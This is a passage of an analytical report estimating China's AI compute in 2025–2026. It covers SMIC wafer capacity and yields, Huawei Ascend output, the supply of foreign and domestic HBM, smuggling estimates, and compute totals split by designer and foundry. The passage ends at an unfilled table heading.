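Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer receives. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Sugon and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. This ranking is consistent with a large share for Huawei, but it isn't precise enough to tell whether that share is 60% or 75%.

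Competition for SMIC's capacity is growing. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a commentary by Liang and Li (July 2026), describes capacity as a more immediate constraint than design ability. Cambricon alone wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 on SMIC's N+2 process. James argues that reaching the target would show that N+2 can support much larger volumes than outsiders think, while a shortfall caused by yield would show the limits of Chinese production. A larger share of capacity for Cambricon lowers Huawei's output but not China's, because SMIC makes the dies either way.

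How Huawei divides its own wafers between phone chips and Ascend is even less certain. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that only a relatively small part of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend, because phone chips are smaller, yield better and make more business sense. They also thought this could change quickly, since SMIC can move wafers from one product to the other.

The Kirin calculation casts doubt on Grunewald's inputs when they are used together. If Huawei gets 75% of 60,000 wafers a month and uses half of its share for AI, it has 22,500 left for everything else it makes, almost three times what its phone chips seem to have needed on average. Huawei also needs server and networking chips, and its newest Kirin uses more silicon because part of its logic sits on a second layer. Even so, either the AI share should be higher than 50%, which would raise the estimate, or the 60,000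 is too high, and correcting it would lower the estimate.

### Which inputs matter most

Die geometry is the only input that has been measured directly, and only for the 910B and 910C, whose die has been photographed in teardowns. The evidence for the 950's die area of about 400 mm² is weaker. In the table below, the ranges for capacity and yield come from the estimates above, while the ranges for the two shares are illustrative.

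| Input | Basis | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer (665 mm²) | measured die and geometry | 76–80 | 1.05 |
| Wafer starts per month | anonymous sources and analysts' models | 20,000–60,000 | 3.0 |
| Huawei's share | inferred from government support | 60–90% | 1.5 |
| AI share of Huawei's wafers | guess, loosely limited by phone sales | 40–80% | 2.0 |
| Yield | analysts' assumptions | 18–65% | 3.6 |

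Yield moves the result most, with capacity close behind. Keeping Grunewald's 75% and 50% fixed and changing only those two inputs gives the following output, in millions of 665 mm² dies a year:

| Wafers per month | 18% yield | 30% yield | 50% yield | 65% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 45,000 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| 60,000 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| 80,000 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.4 | 18.7 |

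The lowest and highest estimates in the table differ by a factor of 14. The low end deserves more weight for 2025 and early 2026, given the revenue check, Nikkei's sources and Mizuho's 30% figure. By late 2026, both capacity and yield have probably risen, and Huawei has moved much of its production to the smaller die.

### Huawei's own factories

All these figures leave out factories that Huawei may control. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of the year, with two more in 2026 (summarised in Free Malaysia Today's *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia’s dependency*, 2025). The three plants together could exceed SMIC's existing output on similar production lines, and SMIC also planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. It was unclear who owned the plants, and Huawei said it had no plans for its own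 factories.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs the factories. Their strongest evidence is their estimate that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer, after buying almost none in 2022. Spending on that scale is hard to explain if Huawei has no factories, although some of the machines went to engineers who take them apart to copy them. The spending also doesn't show what the factories make.

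Nikkei Asia reports that the companies involved include PengXinWei, which runs development and pilot lines for Huawei, and Dongguan Guangmao, which aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Guangmao was founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan. Both companies were preparing for advanced production in early 2026, later than the Financial Times had expected the first plant to open. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust*, published by ChinaTechNews.com (2026), describes an alleged network of 11 Huawei-controlled factories, which Huawei denies. Some of the 11 are for memory, so the total is of little use for estimating how many logic dies the network could make.

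Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is a better-documented addition. It licenses N+2 and N+3 from SMIC and gets technical support from Huawei. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, it is expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. If Hua Hong made 5,000 wafers a month and used them all for Ascends, it would add about 860,000 dies of 665 mm² a year at an 18% yield, or 3 million of the 950's smaller dies at 35%. A new producer would probably start with lower yields than these.

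No public source appears to have measured the output of the Huawei-linked plants. Counting them at their planned size would treat planned capacity as actual production, but leaving them out could make estimates for 2027 much too low.

### How far this capacity depends on imported machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips largely on foreign equipment, and the lithography machines are the hardest to replace. The ASML scanner that China can still import for 7 nm-class chips is the NXT:1980. Patel and colleagues say that even some SMIC factories can get it, and that it could probably print finer circuits if cost didn't matter. But CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists poor access to immersion DUV machines, the class that includes the NXT:1980, among the main limits on Chinese output. Both can be right if SMIC can buy some models for some sites but not enough machines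 to expand quickly.

The same number of scanners can process fewer wafers as processes advance. N+3 needs two rounds of pattern doubling on its finest wires, up from one for N+2, and Ahmad and Wagner expect later processes to need two rounds on more layers. The extra masks and processing steps take up machine time. If, for illustration, a new process needed 20% more scanner exposures per wafer, the same scanners could handle 17% fewer wafers. SMIC can therefore lose capacity by moving to a better process unless it adds machines.

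Chinese companies have stocked up on chipmaking tools ahead of export controls. American controls usually come with enough warning for buyers to guess what they will cover, and Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese factories using these gaps to order years' worth of tools, with several key suppliers earning well over 40% of their revenue in China. They also note that restricted tools can reach China through third countries.

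A stockpile lets SMIC grow for a while after new controls take effect, so a rise in output in 2026 or 2027 isn't evidence that Chinese toolmakers have replaced foreign ones. Controls on spare parts and maintenance would threaten SMIC's current output, while controls on new scanners would mainly threaten its expansion from 45,000 wafers a month to 80,000.

Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers had made meaningful progress except in lithography. An executive at a foreign company that supplies SMIC doubted that Chinese foundries could expand very quickly under the current restrictions. CEIAS says China has reportedly built partial prototypes of EUV lithography machines, but they are probably far from working reliably. Epoch AI doesn't expect China's own advanced lithography machines to make a difference until after 2030.

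## Allowing for foreign memory

A logic die made in Shanghai still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the HBM that laboratories found in Huawei's 910C came from South Korea. If Huawei runs out of HBM, it has to stockpile any extra dies from SMIC. China's output of finished chips depends on the supply of both dies and memory, and in 2026 memory was probably scarcer.

### The scarcer part sets the output

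A 910C needs two logic dies and eight 16 GB stacks of HBM, so:

finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose Huawei has 2.5 million logic dies and 4 million memory stacks. It has enough logic for 1.25 million chips but enough memory for only 500,000, and at an 80% packaging yield it finishes 400,000. Another million stacks would add 100,000 finished chips, while another million logic dies would add none. The same rule applies to the 950DT, which takes two logic dies and four stacks.

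China's requests suggest that memory is the problem. In trade talks in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. Prices suggest the same. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card, while a 950PR cost a little over 80,000. The two versions share a logic die design, so most of the difference must come from the faster memory and what buyers will pay for it. Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) reports that Huawei has even told some clients to find their own HBM.

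### The stockpile from 2024

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates.

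Accounts differ on whether the controls cover HBM2E. Patel and colleagues say they cover anything more advanced than HBM2E, while a later article from the same firm, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), includes HBM2E itself. The second account better explains the rush, because most of the Samsung stock was HBM2E.

Thirteen million stacks would supply 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.3 million after packaging losses. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million, so its work isn't an independent check on the total. It does estimate how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

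| Step | Calculation | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 13 million × 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs, four stacks each | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 | 1.5 million |
| Used in 610,000 910Cs, eight stacks each | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 | 6.1 million |
| Left for 2026 | 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 | 2.8 million |

At 80% packaging yield, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs. This remainder is a small difference between large numbers, so modest errors in them can change it substantially. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the remaining memory would supply only 150,000 chips, and at 90% it would supply 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten points has the same effect.

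Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Their higher shipment figures explain most of the disagreement. If every 2024 Ascend was a 910B and drew on the same stockpile, Huawei needed about 9.8 million stacks for 2024 and 2025, leaving enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. Epoch AI counts only chips from late 2024 onwards because it believes earlier chips used earlier memory.

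### Memory that still gets through

Foreign HBM kept reaching China after the controls. Patel and colleagues reported that the distributors CoAsia Electronics and Faraday had supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, from which a Chinese buyer could remove the memory. Patel and colleagues believed exposing the scheme had ended it. Wang and colleagues describe other routes in 2026, including re-exporting HBM through foreign offices and shipping it in partly assembled modules that do not count as finished AI chips.

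Epoch AI estimates the flow from the two distributors' monthly revenue. It treats revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to memory at $15 per GB, and assumes 80% went to Huawei. For 2025, that is enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used this memory first and saved the same amount of its stockpile, which raises the number of 910Cs Huawei can make in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000.

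Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative, and its price assumption is a weak point. Memory for 150,000 910Cs is about 24 million GB after allowing for packaging losses, which would cost $360 million at Epoch AI's price of $15 per GB. TrendForce says grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If the distributors charged three times Epoch AI's price, the same revenue would cover memory for only 50,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E. The public 910C teardown found HBM2E, but it covered only a few samples and could easily have missed the newer memory.

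### What CXMT and XMC can make

CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but Wang and colleagues think only 5,000 of those went to HBM. They expect HBM to take up about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

The slow start made commercial sense. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT sells almost entirely ordinary memory, and amid a global shortage its operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. Its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect more HBM mainly because they think the Chinese government will push for it.

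Yield is the other obstacle. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work and that 70% of eight-layer stacks survive assembly:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

Taller stacks have lower yields. If every layer carries the same risk, a 12-layer stack survives 0.70^(12 ÷ 8) = 59% of the time, and the overall yield falls to about 21%. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, attributes part of the difficulty to CXMT's bonding method, which joins all the layers at once and can warp thin dies. Export controls didn't cover the bonding machines, so CXMT can solve this problem with practice. Some experts told Zakaria that yield was unlikely to pass 40% before late 2026.

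Caution about CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was justified. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put the yield of CXMT's HBM3E at 20% to 30% in October, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

Forecasts of CXMT's output in 2026 range from about 2 million stacks to about 7 million. The low figure comes from Patel and colleagues. Timing alone can account for a gap of that size. With Epoch AI's five-month production lag, memory for 2026 chips comes from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT climbed steadily from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 towards 30,000 a year later, it started roughly 100,000 wafers in that period. Someone who applied the year-end rate to all twelve months would count 360,000. At 20 stacks per wafer:

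100,000 × 20 = 2.0 million stacks

360,000 × 20 = 7.2 million stacks

Epoch AI says its two timing assumptions, that there is a lag and that 30,000 is a year-end rate, cut its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

Forecasts also assume different wafer allocations, yields and stack sizes. SemiWiki (2026) carried a report that CXMT would use about 60,000 wafers a month for HBM3, twice the figure from Wang and colleagues. A 40% yield instead of 25% would raise output by 60%. Epoch AI's forecast uses 24 GB stacks, and its chip numbers imply that CXMT would make about 1.4 million of them. Those would hold as much memory as 2.1 million of the 16 GB stacks in a 910C, so Epoch AI's total is close to the low forecast, even though the number of stacks is smaller.

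News from 2026 suggests that even 2 million was too high. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described CXMT as in early verification. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited Korean reports from the spring that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and that its suppliers had orders only for a sample run. Edaily later reported that CXMT had missed its target of mass production in the first half of the year. In late October, Reuters' sources expected limited HBM3E production within two months. With a five-month lag, very little of that memory could reach a finished chip before 2027. As of 25 November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026).

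XMC, also called Wuhan Xinxin, is a much smaller source. In March 2024 it sought bids for an HBM line that would handle 3,000 wafers a month, the South China Morning Post reported. That is a tenth of CXMT's planned rate for the end of 2026. Epoch AI models XMC's output as a tenth of CXMT's and assumes Huawei gets all of XMC's share. JHICC also makes small amounts of HBM2E on older processes.

### Where the memory in 2026 Ascends comes from

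Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, in four groups with different memory. The table converts Epoch's median estimates to H100e, counting each 910C as 0.79 and each 950 as 0.51.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e | Foreign memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | not HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 | assumed no |
| 910C | stockpiled HBM, some of it saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 | yes |
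| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 | no |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | yes |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | |

Foreign memory goes into 510,000 of the chips:

510,000 ÷ 1,500,000 = 34% of units

(339,000 + 40,000) ÷ 880,000 = 43% of H100e

The share of compute is higher because the 910C, which uses most of the foreign memory, has a higher rated speed than either 950. About 73% of the HBM in these chips, by capacity, is foreign. The overall share is lower only because half the chips are 950PRs, which Epoch AI believes use no HBM.

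That belief is open to dispute. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0, and TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) describes it as HBM that Huawei developed itself. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops, because the chip has half the 910C's bandwidth and an apparent photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Huawei hasn't said who makes the memory, and its brand is no better evidence of the memory's origin than of the chip's.

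If the 950PR's memory were foreign, 84% of the year's Ascends would contain foreign memory instead of 34%. The memory could be foreign, since Huawei has used both Samsung and CXMT memory in the same phone model. But CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities, so Huawei could probably replace a foreign supplier, which it can't easily do for HBM.

The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM also look doubtful, because CXMT's delays may push many of them into 2027 or lead Huawei to use smuggled memory. The foreign share of H100e rises to 50% if Huawei makes none of them in 2026, and to 57% if it makes all of them with foreign HBM. There is demand for the chip. TrendForce relays a report that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 950DTs for one data centre, half the number in Epoch AI's forecast for the year.

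### Foreign content and lost output

The 43% measures *foreign content*, the share of compute from chips that contain a foreign part. It doesn't show how much Huawei would lose without that part. *Loss of output* measures that:

loss of output = (output with the foreign part − best possible output without it) ÷ output with the foreign part

Suppose Huawei has 1 million logic dies from TSMC, 1.5 million from SMIC and 4.3 million foreign HBM stacks, and that it makes only 910Cs, with a packaging yield of 80%.

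| What is available | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Finished 910Cs | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.5 million | 4.3 million | 430,000 | none |
| No TSMC dies | 1.5 million | 4.3 million | 430,000 | none |
| No TSMC dies, and SMIC makes only 0.8 million | 0.8 million | 4.3 million | 320,000 | 26% |
| No foreign HBM | 2.5 million | none | none | 100% |

The memory is enough for about 1.08 million logic dies. If Huawei uses its TSMC dies first, 93% of the logic in its chips comes from TSMC, yet losing TSMC's dies wouldn't reduce its output that year because SMIC's spare dies would replace them. A teardown laboratory would find TSMC dies in almost every chip and could easily conclude that Huawei couldn't make the chips without them. Without TSMC's dies, Huawei would have fewer left for the following year, so its output might fall then instead.

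Whether this applies to Huawei depends on how many logic dies SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues think that without a memory limit Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, compared with about 300,000 using only Chinese HBM. With that much spare logic capacity, losing the TSMC dies would not reduce Huawei's output. At the low end of the estimates for SMIC, with 20,000 advanced wafers a month and three-eighths of them going to Ascends, Huawei could make all of its 950s but only about 210,000 of the 430,000 910Cs. Losing the TSMC dies would then reduce the year's H100e by up to 20%.

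Losing foreign memory looks worse. Huawei could move the logic dies from the 80,000 950DTs that use smuggled memory into 950PRs, but it would have no HBM for the 910Cs, which account for 339,000 H100e, or 39% of the total. These losses can't simply be added to the losses from TSMC, because both fall largely on the same 910Cs.

Huawei could reduce the loss, as measured in H100e, by making more 950PRs. If SMIC were making the 910C dies, the same number of wafers would yield enough smaller dies for about 1.5 million 950PRs, which would provide more H100e than the 910Cs they replaced. Huawei would need enough packaging capacity, ordinary memory and room on SMIC's newer N+3 process. The 950PRs would also be slow at writing answers, so the loss to Huawei's customers could be large even if it barely showed in H100e. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for leading models at scale,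 and Epoch AI sees no such plan in Huawei's published roadmap.

The loss also depends on when supply stops. Tighter enforcement in 2026 couldn't remove the stockpiled HBM already in China, so it would mainly threaten the 80,000 950DTs that use smuggled memory, about 5% of units. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile by the end of the year, and replacing it would take 4.3 million stacks of 16 GB a year. If CXMT kept to the schedule that Wang and colleagues forecast, and still got 20 stacks from each wafer, it would make about 7.7 million stacks for chips finished in 2027. At its 70% share in Epoch AI's model, Huawei would get 5.4 million, enough to replace the stockpile. But CXMT is already behind that schedule, with HBM production only starting at the end of 2026.

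## Adding up China's AI compute by designer and by foundry

Huawei's Ascends provide only about a quarter of the AI compute that Chinese companies can use. Most of the rest is Nvidia hardware that those companies bought legally, smuggled in or rent abroad, and a national total has to include all of it. In 2026, ChinaTalk published such a total of about 2.8 million H100e, made up of four parts.

| Part | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Basis |
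|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | simulation based on known cases |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | units sold and peak speeds |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | simulation based on known clusters |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | sum of the parts |

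The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have got its overall range by adding up the four ranges. The result is too wide for a 90% range unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, combining the ranges gives roughly 2.2 million to 4.0 million.

### Where the four figures come from

Legal imports are the most certain part of the total. From late 2022, Nvidia sold China special chip models that had almost no buyers elsewhere, so analysts can convert its Chinese revenue into a number of chips. Epoch AI, which supplied much of ChinaTalk's data, attributes about 20% of Nvidia's sales through late 2023 to two of these models, the A800 and H800. For February 2024 to April 2025, it attributes about 13% to the H20.

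China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to 224,000 H100e. It bought only 116,000 H800s, but they add 116,000 H100e because Nvidia had slowed their connections to other chips but not their arithmetic. Older A100s and A800s make up most of the rest. The A100 count is the least reliable, since Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and ChinaTalk had to guess how many went to China.

For smuggled chips, ChinaTalk took an estimate of 140,000 for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025 it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input and records the spread of results. The median was initially 240,000 H100e, but news of an alleged scheme by Supermicro executives to sell about $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised it by 30%, to 312,000.

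Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling through 2025 higher, at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates:

- The first adds up publicly alleged diversions, about 282,000 H100e, then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected. Its median is 530,000.
- The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. Its median is 700,000.

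Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100e. Neither case is settled. The Supermicro indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million of servers reached China, and the Megaspeed figure comes from a gap between the number of chips the company imported and the number in its data centres. Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates are closer for the number of chips (466,000 and 378,000) than for compute, because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than H100s.

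Customs records offer a separate check on ChinaTalk's range. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much compute per dollar as the servers in the Supermicro case, it was about 180,000 H100e. That amount from Malaysia alone makes the bottom of ChinaTalk's range look too low.

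The 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers consists mainly of 600,000 Ascend 910Bs (202,000 H100e) and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs (499,000 H100e). Alibaba's T-Head sold 470,000 chips, but they add only 70,500 H100e because ChinaTalk rates each at 0.15 H100e. Cambricon adds 44,000, Hygon 27,000, Baidu's Kunlunxin 26,000, Enflame 15,000, and four smaller designers a combined 22,000. Several of the smaller counts stop in mid-2025, so the 904,000 total is probably a little low for the end of that year.

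Rented compute is the largest and least certain part. ChinaTalk gave each known cluster a range, then applied a multiplier for unreported clusters. The most important known cluster is in Johor, Malaysia, and involves ByteDance and Oracle. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set outer limits instead. AI chips totaling about 20 million H100e were sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, and King estimates that 9 million were available to rent after allowing for China's own purchases, companies that don't rent out chips and the needs of American AI labs. Known Chinese rentals come to 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. Using 670,000 would cut ChinaTalk's total to about 2.5 million.

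The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. It also reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That delay should matter little, because during training chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same data centre.

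### Why other totals are lower

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is roughly 1 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million, far below ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. Most of the difference comes from what each count includes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its Chinese category excludes smuggled chips and assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Huawei is also the only Chinese designer that Epoch AI tracks.

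ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world total. ChinaTalk took both figures largely from Epoch AI, so the close match is expected.

Epoch AI's newer import data, introduced in October 2026, put China's share of all AI compute since 2022 at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. This figure is based on customs records and production estimates, so it may include smuggled chips that are missing from the ownership data. Selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal inside China, and a buyer there has less reason to hide a shipment from Chinese customs than the seller has to hide it from American investigators.

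### Sorting the total by foundry

To work out where the compute was made, we need to assign each part of ChinaTalk's total to a foundry. Foreign foundries, mainly TSMC, made the imported, smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk did not split the remaining 904,000 H100e, which came from Chinese designers, by foundry, so the foundry-based shares in the next table are our own calculations from ChinaTalk's medians. The "Inside China" total, which excludes rented chips, is 1,816,000 H100e.

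| Assumption | Made in China, H100e | Share of all compute | Share inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Chinese-designed chip counts (designer-based share) | 904,000 | 32% | 50% |
| SMIC made half the Ascend dies; mainland foundries made all other Chinese designs | 554,000 | 19% | 30% |
| TSMC made every Ascend die; mainland foundries made all other Chinese designs | 203,000 | 7% | 11% |
| SMIC made half the Ascend dies; mainland foundries made half of other Chinese designs | 452,000 | 16% | 25% |
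| TSMC made every Ascend die; mainland foundries made half of other Chinese designs | 102,000 | 4% | 6% |

In the second and third rows, foreign foundries made 81% to 93% of the compute that Chinese companies could use, and 70% to 89% of the compute inside China.

The third row is possible only if the stockpile of TSMC-made dies was large enough. The Ascends in ChinaTalk's figures contain 1.9 million logic dies, so at a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have needed about 2.4 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million would have been enough. If the stockpile was 2.0 million, it covered only 84% of the dies needed, and SMIC made at least 16%. In that case, if mainland foundries made all the other Chinese designs, the foundry-based shares are at least 11% of all compute and 17% of compute inside China.

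For the second row to be right, SMIC must have made about 1.2 million working dies over 2024 and 2025. If SMIC started 20,000 advanced wafers a month, used three-eighths of them for Ascends and got 80 dies from each wafer, of which 18% worked, it would make about 1.3 million working dies in a year. Half that rate over two years would have been enough, so the second row is possible too. SMIC could have made more than half, but TSMC probably supplied most of the 2024 chips.

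All of these results fall if other Chinese designers used foreign foundries. Iluvatar, which still has its chips made at TSMC, accounts for 9,600 H100e, so counting it as foreign-made hardly changes them. Adding Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Enflame, which all used foreign foundries in earlier years, brings the amount to 94,000 H100e. That is nearly half of the 203,000 H100e from designers other than Huawei, so the last two rows of the table assume that half was made abroad. The 94,000 figure may overstate the foreign portion for these four companies, since some of them have moved production to China, but T-Head's older chips, which it leaves out, also came from TSMC.

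Smuggling changes the shares but not Chinese production. Across ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips, the designer-based share inside China runs from 33% to 58%. With Epoch AI's median of 660,000, that share is 45%, and the share in the half-SMIC case falls from 30% to 27%.

### An estimate from demand

A companion article from ChinaTalk estimates how many chips are needed for the work that Chinese AI systems do. This estimate and the supply count both came to about 2.8 million H100e, and the results were compared only after both were finished.

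The demand estimate has three steps:

inference: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

training: 298 million H100e-hours ÷ 2,336 hours per chip ≈ 128,000 H100e

whole fleet: 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

*Inference* means running finished models. ChinaTalk estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. It assumes that chips assigned to this work are busy 55% of the time. For training, ChinaTalk starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, adds half for suspected underreporting, and then extends the estimate to other labs. It assumes training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours per chip.

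These two pools add up to 558,000 H100e, a minimum for the chips China needs. ChinaTalk then multiplies that by five, to about 2.8 million, because it assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is working at any moment. It considers 10% to 30% plausible, and the total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The match with the supply count therefore depends on choosing 20%.

The last step, dividing 558,000 by 20% to get 2.8 million, may also count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. Compute in use is about 237,000 H100e for inference and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training. Dividing the sum, 271,000, by 20% gives 1.4 million. A total of 2.8 million would mean that fewer than one chip in ten was busy.

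The two articles also count different things. The demand article describes its fleet as chips that China has purchased, while the supply count includes a million H100e that Chinese companies rent. 558,000 is 31% of the 1.8 million inside China, just outside the demand article's range.

The demand estimate is still useful as a floor. If its workload figures are roughly right, China could not be running its AI services on 200,000 H100e. It can't confirm the individual parts of the supply count, because a chatbot's traffic doesn't show whether the chips behind it were smuggled or rented, or who made them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later put the two results at roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million and warned that a single total hides differences in quality.

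The method also works poorly for projecting growth. ChinaTalk calculated that if inference grew fivefold in 2026, China's fleet would reach about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. No estimate of China's purchases and production comes near that. Growth in inference would have to come mostly from using chips more fully or from more efficient models, and then the 20% figure would no longer hold.

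### The H200s that didn't arrive

In early 2026 Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire compute equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported H200s would provide about 60% and Huawei's Ascends about 25%. Smuggled chips and Ascends illegally made abroad would provide the rest. At roughly 2.5 H100e per B300, the total is about 800,000 H100e, including about 480,000 from H200s.

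An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so it counts as 1 H100e, almost seven times as much as an H20. The United States had agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy H200s, and in January 2026 it began reviewing applications individually. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, when it paused production to wait for Beijing's approval. In mid-March, Nvidia said it would restart production.

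Beijing held up most of the imports. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Those chips have more computing power than all of China's earlier legal imports combined.

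Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of these chips, from the H200's Hopper generation, in the quarter ending 25 October. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had included none in its sales forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

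In the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, H100s cost about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. At that price, the $2.4 billion in sales comes to roughly 96,000 chips, or fewer if H200s cost more. Reuters found that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, so the number running in mainland China may be well below 96,000.

The 600,000 in Hong Kong are harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because they would be worth about $15 billion, six times the quarter's sales. Nvidia may still have owned many of them or recorded the sales earlier, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number. In any case, Grunewald was roughly right about how many H200s Nvidia could supply but wrong about how many Beijing would let in.

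### What China added in 2026

| Source of new compute | Grunewald's forecast, H100e | Later evidence, H100e |
|---|---|---|
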